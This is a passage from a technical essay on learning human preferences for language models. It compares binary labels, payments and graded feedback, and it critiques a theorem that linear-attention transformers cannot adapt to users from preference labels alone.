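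Even if people paid real money, the prices they gave might disagree with their choices. Most people choose a 94% chance of $4.75 over a 19% chance of $23.50, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, explain this by the difficulty of comparing a long shot with a sum of money, which pulls the long shot's price towards the middle of the range of prices offered. If prices for responses were pulled towards the middle in the same way, they would understate large improvements and overstate small ones. This may not happen, because Whitfill and Slocum's labelers typed a number into a box instead of choosing from a list of prices.

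*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement between choices and prices need not mean that preferences are unstable, because each method has its own noise. Of 747 earlier experiments on risk, 80 to 90% were compatible with stable preferences. But a more powerful test, on experiments that collected both measures from the same people, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. That test also assumed that the noise follows a bell curve, so the rejections could be due to that assumption instead. The deviations went in both directions about equally often, so a developer can't correct the prices with a single adjustment.

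Other kinds of feedback require less of labelers. *Beyond choice* (2014) found that people's judgments of how strongly they preferred one lottery to another changed in the expected direction when the lotteries changed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", and learns the reward gaps at which people move from one grade to the next. Its predictions were within one grade of the true label about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses only the order of strengths, such as whether a person prefers A to B more strongly than C to D. Under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the reward function up to a scale factor and a constant. The method infers the rankings from indirect signs of strength, such as agreement between annotators, and compares those signs only within groups of similar labels.

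### What the payments changed

On held-out data, the model trained on payments predicted them with 55.92% lower squared error than the model trained on binary labels. Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as evidence that the payments contain information that Bradley-Terry training misses. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because only the first model was trained to predict payments, and it would have learned their typical size even if the sizes had been random.

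They also argue, mistakenly, that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic one. The model assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in a single comparison, but doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary across comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum's experiment on whole models gives better evidence. They took two models that differed on only three prompts and asked labelers for binary labels, payments and an overall choice between the models. They then used DPO and CDPO separately to choose a mixture of the two. CDPO put more weight on the model the labeler preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%, with ties counted as right for both. So the payments contain information about trade-offs that the binary labels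 lack. But the binary labels were enough in about five cases out of six, so the theorem's worst case was not typical here.

In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true preferences, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The set-up favoured CDPO, which received the exact reward gaps, while DPO received only their signs. Noisy labels would have given DPO some information about the strength of preferences.

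The results from real payments are more modest.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelers' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

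CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum predicted. However, they report no margins of error for these results, and most of the accuracies are close to chance. The gain in payment-weighted agreement also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It was 3.9 percentage points at the main setting, 28.4 with a much weaker penalty and 5.4 with a stronger one.

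### Labels as votes

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify how much a developer can lose by using only ordinal labels. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and assume that further training changes only which strategy the model uses for which question. The model has far fewer strategies and internal representations than there are questions, so it must treat many questions alike. In their setup, the developer can ask which of any two strategies gives the better response to any question, and always gets the correct answer.

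Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, the rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The table adds numbers to one of their examples, for a model that must use the same strategy on all three questions.

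| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total reward | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda count picks A, although C has the highest total. A voting rule that picked C would fail if C were worth only 0.1 on each question. The order of the strategies on each question would not change, so the rule would still pick C, but A would be the best choice.

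The theorem states that for every pretrained model and training algorithm, there is a reward function for which the ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward achieved is at least a constant times the square root of the number of strategies. If the number of strategies quadruples, the bound doubles. This holds even when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 on each question.

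The proof divides the questions into groups that favour different strategies but that the model can't reliably distinguish. After the algorithm's choice is fixed, the proof sets the rewards so that the most is at stake on the questions the algorithm handles badly, without changing any labels. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical training runs lose this much.

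Zhao and colleagues suggest reasoning as a practical example. Backtracking to check a step corrects some answers but is unnecessary in most, so labelers may prefer answers that skip it. They tested this on 50 questions, using Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human labeler. It usually chose the direct answer over the one that backtracked. But both answers in each pair were correct, so the test left out cases in which backtracking corrects a mistake that the direct answer would contain.

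Some kinds of noise in the labels provably don't help reveal how much someone cares. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability r(A)/(r(A) + r(B)), where r is the reward. Multiplying every reward on one question by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so labels can't show which questions matter more. The bound in this case grows in proportion to the number of strategies. The usual Bradley-Terry formula avoids the problem only because it assumes that a given reward gap produces the same odds on every question.

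Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make the role of this assumption explicit. When a person's choices are noiseless, a loss that grows with the square root of the number of options is unavoidable. Enough choices by one person with standard Bradley-Terry noise would remove that loss. (Mixing the labels of different people creates a further loss.)

Adding a few numerical (cardinal) ratings can also remove most of the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that such ratings can keep the loss below a fixed factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

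### What makes people inconsistent

Experiments support part of the Bradley-Terry assumption. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students to choose between 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each. They used choices between 20 other pairs to estimate how much each student valued different prizes and risks. Students were less consistent when the estimated values of the two lotteries were close. This pattern would not appear if consistency had nothing to do with strength of preference, as the impossibility theorems in effect assume.

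One pair of lotteries in the same experiment was an exception that resembles the spelling error. One lottery was better than the other on any reasonable view of risk, but only slightly. The difference in value was as small as in the hardest pairs, yet only 4 of the 103 students chose inconsistently.

Shubatt and Yang have a theory that accounts for both findings. They propose that consistency depends on the reward gap divided by the total size of the differences between the options. For the linear rewards used here, the ratio is

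|sum over k of theta_k d-phi_k| / (sum over k of |theta_k d-phi_k|),

where k runs over the features. The top line lets advantages and disadvantages cancel, and the bottom line doesn't. The ratio is 1, its highest value, whenever one option is at least as good on every feature.

If correcting the spelling error is worth 0.2 and correcting the medical error is worth 100, the ratios are 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 100/100 = 1, so the theory predicts equal consistency, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example. Suppose the accurate medical answer also has an unfriendly tone, which lowers its value by 20. The gap falls to 80 and the ratio to 80/120 = 0.67. People should then choose this answer less consistently than they choose correct spelling, although the gap is 400 times as large.

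Shubatt and Yang tested the theory by asking people to choose the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer whose usage they knew. Each plan had two to four kinds of fee and a definite cost, so the researchers didn't have to estimate its value. When one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time. With the hardest trade-offs, they changed it more than four times as often. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans.

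The evidence therefore favours a position between the two assumptions. How consistently someone chooses an option indicates how strongly they prefer it when the comparisons involve similar trade-offs, but the Bradley-Terry model overstates the importance of small improvements that have no drawbacks. This error comes partly from the curve the model uses to convert preference strength into choice probabilities, rather than from the labels. Shubatt and Yang prove that binary choices still identify the feature weights under their own model. Doubling every weight leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the weights are determined only up to a common scale, but that is enough to rank language models for one person if the same features matter on every prompt.

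People in these experiments chose between lotteries, phone plans and payments at different dates, which have a few clearly stated features, rather than between responses from a language model. The exception in the experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rests on a single pair of lotteries, and Whitfill and Slocum's two errors come from a thought experiment. Researchers could test the link directly by having the same people compare the same responses several times, then checking whether their consistency predicts what they would give up for the better one. Whitfill and Slocum's training data can't be used for this test because only one labeler judged each comparison.

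## A theorem that labels alone cannot support adaptation

Sun and colleagues leave aside whether choices show how much someone cares and assume that every user follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same amount of noise, so unlimited and varied labels would determine each user's theta. They prove that a simple transformer trained on many people's labels can still predict the wrong choice probabilities for a user, however many labels that user supplies. They conclude that binary labels alone can't support adaptation. The theorem is correct, but the failure comes from how this transformer processes the labels.

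### From a prompt to a matrix

In in-context adaptation, the user's past choices are part of the model's input and the model's weights stay fixed. Sun and colleagues arrange the input as a matrix with one column for each comparison. A column contains the features of the first response, the features of the second, and the label. The last column, called the query, describes a new pair of responses and has a blank where the label should be. The model has to predict the missing label. Since only feature differences affect choices, the matrix can be written more compactly. An input with three of Ruth's choices might look like this:

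| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in brevity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in detail | -1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Label | +1 | -1 | +1 | ? |

An ordinary transformer processes its input with attention layers. An attention layer scores each column for its relevance to the query, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and takes a weighted average of the columns. The theorem is about a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), the formula for such a layer is

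E + W_PV E (E^T W_KQ E) / N,

where E is the input matrix, N is the number of labelled comparisons, and W_PV and W_KQ are the two matrices that training adjusts.

Most entries of those two matrices are of no use for this task. Research on linear regression, including *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), led to a standard simplification that keeps only an entry that copies the labels and a block U that compares feature differences. The layer's output for the query is then

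score = (1/N) × [sum over i of z_i d-phi_i^T U d-phi_q],

where d-phi_q is the query's feature difference. The model predicts that the user will pick the second response with probability sigma(score).

Each term in the sum measures how closely a past comparison resembles the query, and the label determines whether it counts for or against the second response. U and d-phi_q are the same in every term, so averaging z_i d-phi_i first and then applying U gives the same result. That average is the label moment, estimated from N labels. This transformer is therefore a linear reader, meaning that it uses only the label moment from each user and applies the same matrix to every user's moment. For Ruth's three choices, the average is (2/3, -2/3). If U were the identity matrix, the score would be 4/3 and the model would predict a 79% chance that she picks the second response.

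The simplification seems to lose little. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) derives the behavior of a nearly identical reader and compares this theory with a linear-attention layer with all its matrices trained. The full layer's outputs closely matched the theory.

### What training finds

Sun and colleagues choose U to minimise the usual logistic loss,

L_N(U) = -E[log sigma(z_q × score)],

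where z_q is the user's actual label on the query. The average runs over a whole population of users, so this amounts to training on unlimited users with N labelled comparisons each. As N grows, each user's average approaches mu(theta), and the loss approaches a limiting loss that has mu(theta) in the score.

Theorem 1 compares the best U for the two losses. It assumes that feature differences have length at most B, that the size of U is at most R, and that the comparisons and users vary enough to cover every direction. Both losses are then strongly convex, so each has a single lowest point and training can't get stuck at a worse solution. The losses differ by at most R²B⁴/(2N), and the distance between their lowest points shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The noise in the label moment shrinks more slowly, like 1/sqrt(N), but it averages to zero, so its first-order effect on the loss cancels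 and only its square remains.

Theorem 2 states that for some distribution of comparisons, some population of training users and some user, the predicted choice probabilities differ from the true ones even with unlimited labels from everyone. Because this error remains in the limit, neither poor optimisation nor short histories can explain it.

### The proof in numbers

Sun and colleagues prove Theorem 2 with an example that has only one feature. Call it brevity, and suppose that the second response is equally often 1 unit briefer or 1 unit longer than the first. A user with weight theta then has the label moment

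m = tanh(theta/2).

They choose a population in which m is equally likely to be anything between -1 and 1. A person's probability of picking the shorter response is (1 + m)/2, so these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population.

At the best U, a small change in U leaves the loss unchanged. This means that m × (tanh(Um/2) - m) averages to zero over the population, and because m is uniform, the condition becomes

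integral from 0 to 1 of m tanh(Um/2) dm = 1/3.

The solution is U = 2.60. The table shows what a reader with this U predicts for users with different weights.

| Weight theta | Label moment m | Score 2.60 × m | Predicted chance of picking the briefer response | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 1.96 | 0.753 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
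| 3 | 0.905 | 2.35 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 2.59 | 0.93 | 0.998 |

To predict a user's choices correctly, U would have to equal theta / tanh(theta/2). This is 2.16 for a user with theta = 1 and 6.03 for one with theta = 6, so no single U works for both. The trained reader is right only about users who don't care about brevity and users whose weight is 1.96 or -1.96. It overstates preferences weaker than that and understates stronger ones. Since m is at most 1, the score is at most 2.60, so the reader never predicts a choice with more than 93% confidence.

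The errors in this example are modest, averaging 2.7 percentage points over the population and never exceeding 7, and they first appear with three labels per user. If the reader trains on one label per user, the best U is ln 2, and the reader predicts that a user will repeat their one recorded choice with probability 2/3. With two labels per user, the best U is ln 3, and the prediction after two matching choices is 3/4. Both predictions are exactly those an ideal statistician who knew the population would make. With three labels, the ideal predictions are 80% after three matching choices and 60% after a two-to-one split, but the reader gives 79.6% and 61.2%.

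The paper's appendix correctly computes the label moment as tanh(theta/2) but later halves it by mistake, which doubles the best U to about 5.2. The proof then reaches a contradiction because U is below 6, while any user with theta above 6 needs a U above 6. The contradiction still holds with the correct constant, and the result becomes slightly stronger because the reader already understates preferences once theta passes 1.96.

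### Whether the labels are to blame

Sun and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. As theta varies, the label moment traces out a curved surface, which a matrix can rotate or stretch but not flatten. In linear regression, the corresponding moment is E[d-phi d-phi^T] theta, which is linear in theta, so one matrix can undo it for every user. This is why linear attention works well on that problem.

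This explanation is sound, but the example doesn't support their further inference that preference labels are not statistically sufficient for robust adaptation and that learning from labels alone is "fundamentally insufficient". The label moment determines theta exactly whenever the comparisons are varied enough, as they are here. The reader therefore receives all the information needed to predict each user's choices, but applies the wrong function to it.

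In the one-feature example, the error can be fixed without a more powerful network. The label moment is already an average of choices, so the chance that the user picks the second response is (1 + m d-phi_q)/2. A reader with U = 1 that used this straight line in place of sigma would be exactly right for every user. The reader in the theorem goes wrong because it applies an S-shaped curve to a quantity that has already passed through one. The straight line works only because every comparison here involves the same contrast. With several features, a learner must in effect carry out logistic regression on the user's labels, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs a deeper transformer with softmax that does this, one step per layer. Theorem 2 covers a single linear layer, so it can't justify the claim that even expressive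 architectures must fail.

Another classification problem also shows that a linear reader can succeed with binary labels. Suppose that examples labelled +1 cluster around a point c and examples labelled -1 cluster around -c, with the same bell-shaped spread Sigma. The log-odds of the label for an example x are then 2c^T Sigma^(-1) x, and the average of label times features is c. A linear reader with U = 2 Sigma^(-1) therefore gives the right probabilities for every c. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that gradient descent brings a single linear-attention layer to its global optimum on problems of this kind. The important difference is that the distribution of x changes with c here, while Sun and colleagues assume that everyone sees comparisons from the same distribution. Whether a linear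 reader succeeds thus depends on how the features and labels are related.

Sun and colleagues also attribute the failure to lost information about magnitude, writing that binary comparisons "encode only the sign" of the reward gap. This is roughly true of one label, but repeated Bradley-Terry labels also carry information about the gap's size. Two labels on the same comparison match 61% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.5% of the time when it is 6. The paper's formula for the label moment also contradicts the claim, because it contains tanh(gap/2), which grows with the size of the gap.

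*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that we can't separate the size of the gap from the person's consistency even with repeated labels, which is why Ines and Paul were indistinguishable. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Theorem 2, because Sun and colleagues assume that all users are equally consistent.

The proof also does not depend on the user being new. The population in the example includes weights of every size, and about 1 user in 200 has a weight above 6 or below -6. Training on unlimited users would include many people like the one for whom the reader fails, and the reader would still fail for them. It fails in this example because one matrix has to work for people whose preferences differ in strength.

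### Right choices with wrong probabilities

The reader in the one-feature example never ranks the wrong response higher, no matter how wrong its probabilities are. Its score, 2.60 × tanh(theta/2) × d-phi_q, always has the same sign as the true gap, theta × d-phi_q. Its accuracy at identifying the response with the higher reward would therefore be 100%.

The scores for any one user are the true reward gaps multiplied by a positive number, about 1.20 for the user with theta = 1 and 0.43 for the user with theta = 6, which is all a developer needs for some purposes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers training a language model to maximize reward while staying within a fixed distance of its starting point. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which model is best under that limit, so a developer could use the reader's scores to train the right model for each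 user. But if the developer instead used the same penalty weight for everyone, the model for the user with theta = 6 would move too little towards short responses, because the scores understate how much that user values them.

The errors matter more when a developer combines scores across users. Suppose one user has a weight of 6 on brevity and three others each have a weight of -1. The average reward gap is (6 - 3)/4 = 0.75 in favour of the brief response. The reader's scores are 2.59 for the first user and -1.20 for each of the others, which average to -0.25. A developer who averaged the scores would choose the long response as the default, even though the reader ranked the responses correctly for all four users.

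Probabilities also matter when a system must decide whether it has enough information about a user or should ask another question. Rysmakhanov and colleagues argue that a good predictor must give calibrated probabilities, not only the correct sign. If a predictor is calibrated, events it gives an 80% probability, for example, happen 80% of the time.

### When the reader picks the wrong response

With two or more features, a linear reader can also get the ranking wrong. Sun and colleagues don't work through such a case, but a small extension of their example shows this. Suppose each labelled comparison varies either brevity or detail by 1 unit, in either direction, and leaves the other unchanged. A user with theta = (6, 3) likes both and values a unit of brevity twice as much as a unit of detail.

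In the query, this user must now choose between brevity and detail. The second response is 1 unit briefer but has 1.5 units less detail, so d-phi_q = (1, -1.5). The true reward gap is 6 - 4.5 = 1.5, and the user picks the second response 82% of the time.

The user's average labels are tanh(3) = 0.995 on the brevity comparisons and tanh(1.5) = 0.905 on the detail comparisons. (The label moment contains half of each, because each feature varies in only half of the comparisons.) If the training data treats the two features alike, and treats liking a feature and disliking it alike, then the best U is a positive multiple of the identity matrix. The score is therefore a positive multiple of

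0.995 - 1.5 × 0.905 = -0.36,

which has the wrong sign. If the weights on each feature have the same distribution as in the one-feature example and are independent, and the training queries also vary one feature at a time, the reader gives the second response a 28% chance.

The curve maps weights of 6 and 3 to nearly equal numbers, so the reader treats brevity as 1.10 times as valuable as detail when it is twice as valuable. It picks the wrong response whenever gaining a unit of brevity means losing between 1.10 and 2 units of detail. Including such trade-offs among the training queries wouldn't help, because the best U would still treat the two features alike as long as the data remained symmetric. A matrix that gave extra weight to brevity would suit this user but do worse for someone with theta = (3, 6). The label moment still determines both users' parameters, so the error again comes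 from the reader.

Errors this large require strong preferences, because the curve tanh(gap/2) is nearly straight for small gaps. For a user with theta = (1, 0.5), the average labels are 0.462 and 0.245, which are almost in the correct 2:1 ratio. The reader goes wrong only when gaining a unit of brevity means giving up between 1.89 and 2 units of detail. The average Arena user's preference for a response with a table, for example, corresponds to a gap of only 0.16. Gaps between whole responses can be much larger, since they add up many such differences.

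### Comparisons that preserve the direction of theta

Under some distributions of feature differences, a linear reader can rank every pair of responses correctly for every user. Write t for the reward gap d-phi · theta and Sigma for E[d-phi d-phi^T]. The label moment is the average of tanh(t/2) d-phi. Suppose that, among all comparisons with the same gap t, the average feature difference is always t times one fixed vector. That vector must be Sigma theta / (theta^T Sigma theta), and so

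mu(theta) = c Sigma theta, where c = E[t tanh(t/2)] / (theta^T Sigma theta).

A reader with U = Sigma^(-1) gives the query a score of c × (d-phi_q · theta). As in the one-feature example, this is the true gap times a positive number, c, so every ranking is correct.

Feature differences meet the condition if they follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, or more generally any elliptical distribution produced by multiplying a uniformly random direction by a random length and then by a fixed matrix. The comparisons that varied one feature at a time don't meet it. A gap of 6 came only from brevity and a gap of 3 only from detail, so the average feature difference pointed in different directions at different gaps.

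Goldstein, Minsker and Wei (2016), in *Structured signal recovery from non-linear and heavy-tailed measurements*, credit the Gaussian case of this result to Brillinger in 1983 and the elliptical case to Li and Duan in 1989. Multiplying the label moment by Sigma^(-1) gives the same answer as ordinary linear regression of the labels on the feature differences. Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, show that with Gaussian features the expected squared error is smallest at a multiple of the true parameter, whatever curve produced the labels, so linear regression can work even though the labels are binary. They split each measurement into a part that depends on the true parameter and an independent part, and the independent part averages out.

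The multiple still depends on how strong the user's preferences are. With independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the label moment has length 0.41 for a user whose theta has length 1 and 0.76 for a user whose theta has length 6. U must be 2.4 times the identity matrix for the first user and 7.8 times for the second, so the reader can't give correct probabilities for both with the same U.

Rysmakhanov and colleagues study the case where everyone's theta has the same length, so one multiple is enough. With unlimited training users and labels, their reader recovers the true log-odds, so both its probabilities and its rankings are right. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't hold for every population. When the features are Gaussian, the reader fails in the limit only if users differ in how strongly they feel. With limited data, it can be overconfident or underconfident, and adding training users doesn't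 always improve its calibration, even when it reduces the noise in its predictions.

Even then, training may not find the reader that ranks correctly. Suppose the features are Gaussian as before and the training users form two groups, one that cares only about brevity, with theta = (6, 0) or (-6, 0), and one that cares only about detail, with theta = (0, 1) or (0, -1). A diagonal U with entries 7.8 and 2.4 predicts everyone's choice probabilities correctly, so training selects it. A new user with theta = (1, 1) has a label moment with two equal entries, but the reader multiplies the first by 7.8 and the second by 2.4, so it weights brevity more than three times as heavily as detail. If the second response is 1 unit briefer and has 2 units less detail, the true gap is -1, but the score is positive. Unlimited labels from the new user wouldn't correct this. This is a clearer failure to adapt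 than the one in the proof of Theorem 2, because the reader ranks responses wrongly for the new user despite predicting choice probabilities correctly for everyone in its training population. The identity matrix would have ranked responses correctly for the training users and the new user.

Other feature distributions can distort the estimated direction of theta differently. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, consider noiseless labels and features that are always +1 or -1. The parameters (1, 0.5) and (1, -0.5) then produce identical labels, because the first feature always decides the choice. Bradley-Terry noise makes the two distinguishable, but a linear reader can still get the relative weights wrong. If both features take the values +1 and -1 independently, the user with theta = (6, 3) has a label moment of (0.952, 0.047).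 A linear reader that treats the features alike would estimate brevity to be about 20 times as important as detail, whereas in the one-at-a-time comparisons it estimated them to be nearly equal.

Ai and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result that covers logistic labels. When the features are independent and not too prone to extreme values, the error in the estimated direction has an upper bound that depends on the largest weight relative to the length of theta. So if a person's tastes depend on many features and none dominates, the label moment points in nearly the right direction even if the features aren't Gaussian. The result might apply to reward models, which use thousands of internal numbers as features, but those numbers are unlikely to be independent.

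### The limits that Sun and colleagues acknowledge

Sun and colleagues say they simplified to linear attention to make the mathematics tractable, and they leave guarantees for more complex architectures to future work. They also acknowledge that response time, the additional signal they propose, may be hard to measure reliably.

They do believe that the problem extends to ordinary transformers, and cite their experiments with GPT-2 as evidence. Those experiments measure accuracy, or how often the model predicts the right choice. Theorem 2 is about probabilities, and in its only worked example the reader always favours the response with the higher reward. A drop in accuracy on new users therefore needs a further explanation, such as distorted trade-offs between features or a matrix fitted too closely to the training population.

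## Which learners can read the labels

Logistic regression can learn a new user's preferences from labels alone. A developer fits it separately to each user, so differences between a new user and earlier ones can't cause errors. The linear reader in Theorem 2 carries out only the first step of this method. Deeper transformers can carry out the remaining steps, but whether they learn to depends on their training data.

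### Logistic regression for one user

Logistic regression looks for the theta that makes a user's labels most probable. With n labelled comparisons, it maximises

(1/n) × [sum over i of log sigma(z_i d-phi_i · theta)].

At the maximum the slope is zero, which means that

(1/n) × [sum over i of tanh(d-phi_i · theta / 2) d-phi_i] = (1/n) × [sum over i of z_i d-phi_i].

The left side is the label moment expected from someone with parameter theta who answered the same comparisons as the user, and the right side is the user's observed label moment. The method picks the theta that makes the two equal.

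A computer can easily maximize this function because every local maximum is also a global maximum. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons vary in every direction, the label moment determines theta, so the estimate converges to the user's true theta as labels accumulate. This is true even for a user unlike anyone in the training data.

With few labels, there may be no finite estimate. If brevity is the only feature and a user picks the briefer response eight times out of eight, a larger weight on brevity always makes the labels more probable. The same is true whenever some theta predicts every label correctly. Rysmakhanov and colleagues cite a classical result that, with many features and purely random labels, such a theta almost certainly exists when there are fewer than two comparisons per feature. The threshold is higher when the labels follow a real preference. Developers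 usually handle this by adding a small penalty on the length of theta, which has less effect as labels accumulate.

### A linear reader takes one step

Software for logistic regression typically starts from theta = 0 and improves the guess repeatedly. In gradient ascent, each step is

new theta = theta + P × (observed moment - expected moment at theta),

where the matrix P, called a preconditioner, sets the size of the step in each direction. At theta = 0 every tanh is zero, so the expected moment is zero and the first step gives P × (observed moment). The linear reader's score for a query is the dot product of d-phi_q with U^T × (observed moment). It is therefore the reward gap that logistic regression would predict after one step from zero, with P = U^T.

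This interpretation comes from research on linear regression. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported that a trained linear-attention layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) proved that linear attention can also take such a step for classification, and found that trained layers do so.

The table shows the effect of further steps in the one-feature example for a user with theta = 2. The observed moment is tanh(1) = 0.762, and P is 2.

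| Step | Guess before the step | Expected moment | Observed minus expected | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.762 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.642 | 0.120 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.707 | 0.055 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.733 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 1.995 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 1.997 |

A linear reader with U = 2 stops after the first row. Repeated steps with the same P also work for other users. For a user with theta = 1, the guesses are 0.92, 0.98 and 1.00. The same rule for correcting the guess works for both users, although no single U would.

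Strong preferences take longer to learn because the curve is nearly flat there and each correction is small. For a user with theta = 6, the guess needs about 80 steps to pass 5.4. Newton's method, which multiplies each correction by the inverse of the matrix J at the current guess, passes 5.4 in five steps and reaches 6.00 in seven.

After the first step, the learner needs more than the label moment. It must return to the comparisons, compute tanh(d-phi_i · theta / 2) for each one at its current guess, and average the results. In linear regression, the prediction is a linear function of the guess, so a stack of linear-attention layers can take further steps. With choices, the prediction follows a tanh curve, which some part of the network has to compute. In an ordinary transformer, either the softmax in the attention layers or the small neural networks between those layers can do this.

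### Transformers that take more steps

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that transformers can perform logistic regression in context. In their construction, each layer takes approximately one gradient step. The layer's many attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel, together approximate the logistic curve by adding up straight-line pieces.

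The guarantee applies when the features are Gaussian, the length of theta is at most some fixed limit, and the number of labels N is at least a constant times the number of features d. For each N, there is one transformer, with a number of layers that grows like log N, whose predicted choice probabilities have an average squared error of at most a constant times d/N. This error bound holds for every user whose theta is within the limit, even if no one like that user contributed to training. Doubling N halves the bound, so the error approaches zero as N grows, whereas the linear reader's does not.

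This disproves the claim by Sun and colleagues that even expressive transformers can't adapt from labels alone. But the construction is not practical. Its bound on the number of attention heads grows roughly as d³N for d features and N labels, which is 100,000 for 10 features and 100 labels, before the constant factor. The construction also replaces the softmax in attention with a simpler function.

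*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes a transformer that emulates Newton's method for logistic regression with a penalty. Greater accuracy requires little extra depth, but halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the network's width by 16.

Softmax can make such constructions much smaller. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao need only one head per layer. If theta is the current guess, the layer gives comparison i the weight

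exp(-z_i d-phi_i · theta) / [sum over j of exp(-z_j d-phi_j · theta)],

so the choices that the guess explains worst count most. The layer then adds a multiple of the weighted average of z_i d-phi_i to the guess. This is exactly one step of a variant of gradient descent on the exponential loss, the average of exp(-z_i d-phi_i · theta).

Zhang and Cao assume that labels contain no noise, so their transformer can recover only the direction of theta. With L layers and n labels, the error in the direction is at most of order log(n)/L + d/n, ignoring some logarithmic factors. Adding layers shrinks the first term, and adding labels shrinks the second.

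The construction also works for noisy Bradley-Terry labels, although the paper does not discuss them. For a comparison with reward gap g, the expected exponential loss of a predicted score s is sigma(g) exp(-s) + sigma(-g) exp(s), which is smallest at s = g/2. So with unlimited labels, the loss is smallest at half the user's true parameter theta. Each layer takes a gradient descent step on the logarithm of the loss, which is convex, so enough small steps reach that minimum. Doubling the result gives theta, including its length.

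A single softmax layer can also avoid the error in Theorem 2 by averaging the labels of past comparisons that resemble the query. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this averaging as a gradient step that uses a measure of similarity in place of the raw features. If nearly all the weight falls on comparisons almost identical to the query, a network that outputs (1 + average)/2 without applying sigma approaches the right probability for any user as labels accumulate. This method needs far more labels than logistic regression because, with many features, few past comparisons closely resemble the query.

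### Pretrained models for tables

Transformers already learn from labels in context on a large scale, in software for analysing tables. TabPFN, from Prior Labs, is a family of such models. The user supplies a table with only some rows labelled, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Ruth's choices would fit this format, with each comparison as a row, each feature difference as a column, and her choice as the label.

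Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on artificial tables. A program generated each table from a random network of causes and effects, and the developers tried to make them as varied as possible. Training used more than 8 trillion tokens, the units of data the model processes. The model handles up to a million labelled rows.

On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, TabPFN-3 beat tuned ensembles of each of three leading tree-based methods more than 80% of the time. It also had the best average rank on 274 datasets from the TALENT benchmark. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, which nobody had trained on images, on the raw pixels of handwritten digits. Its accuracy rose from 22.5% with one example of each digit to 98.6% with 2,000.

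TabPFN doesn't always beat simpler methods. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared an earlier version of TabPFN with logistic regression fitted to each dataset, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. TabPFN scored higher on a breast cancer dataset (0.885 to 0.852) but lower on another dataset (0.952 to 1.000).

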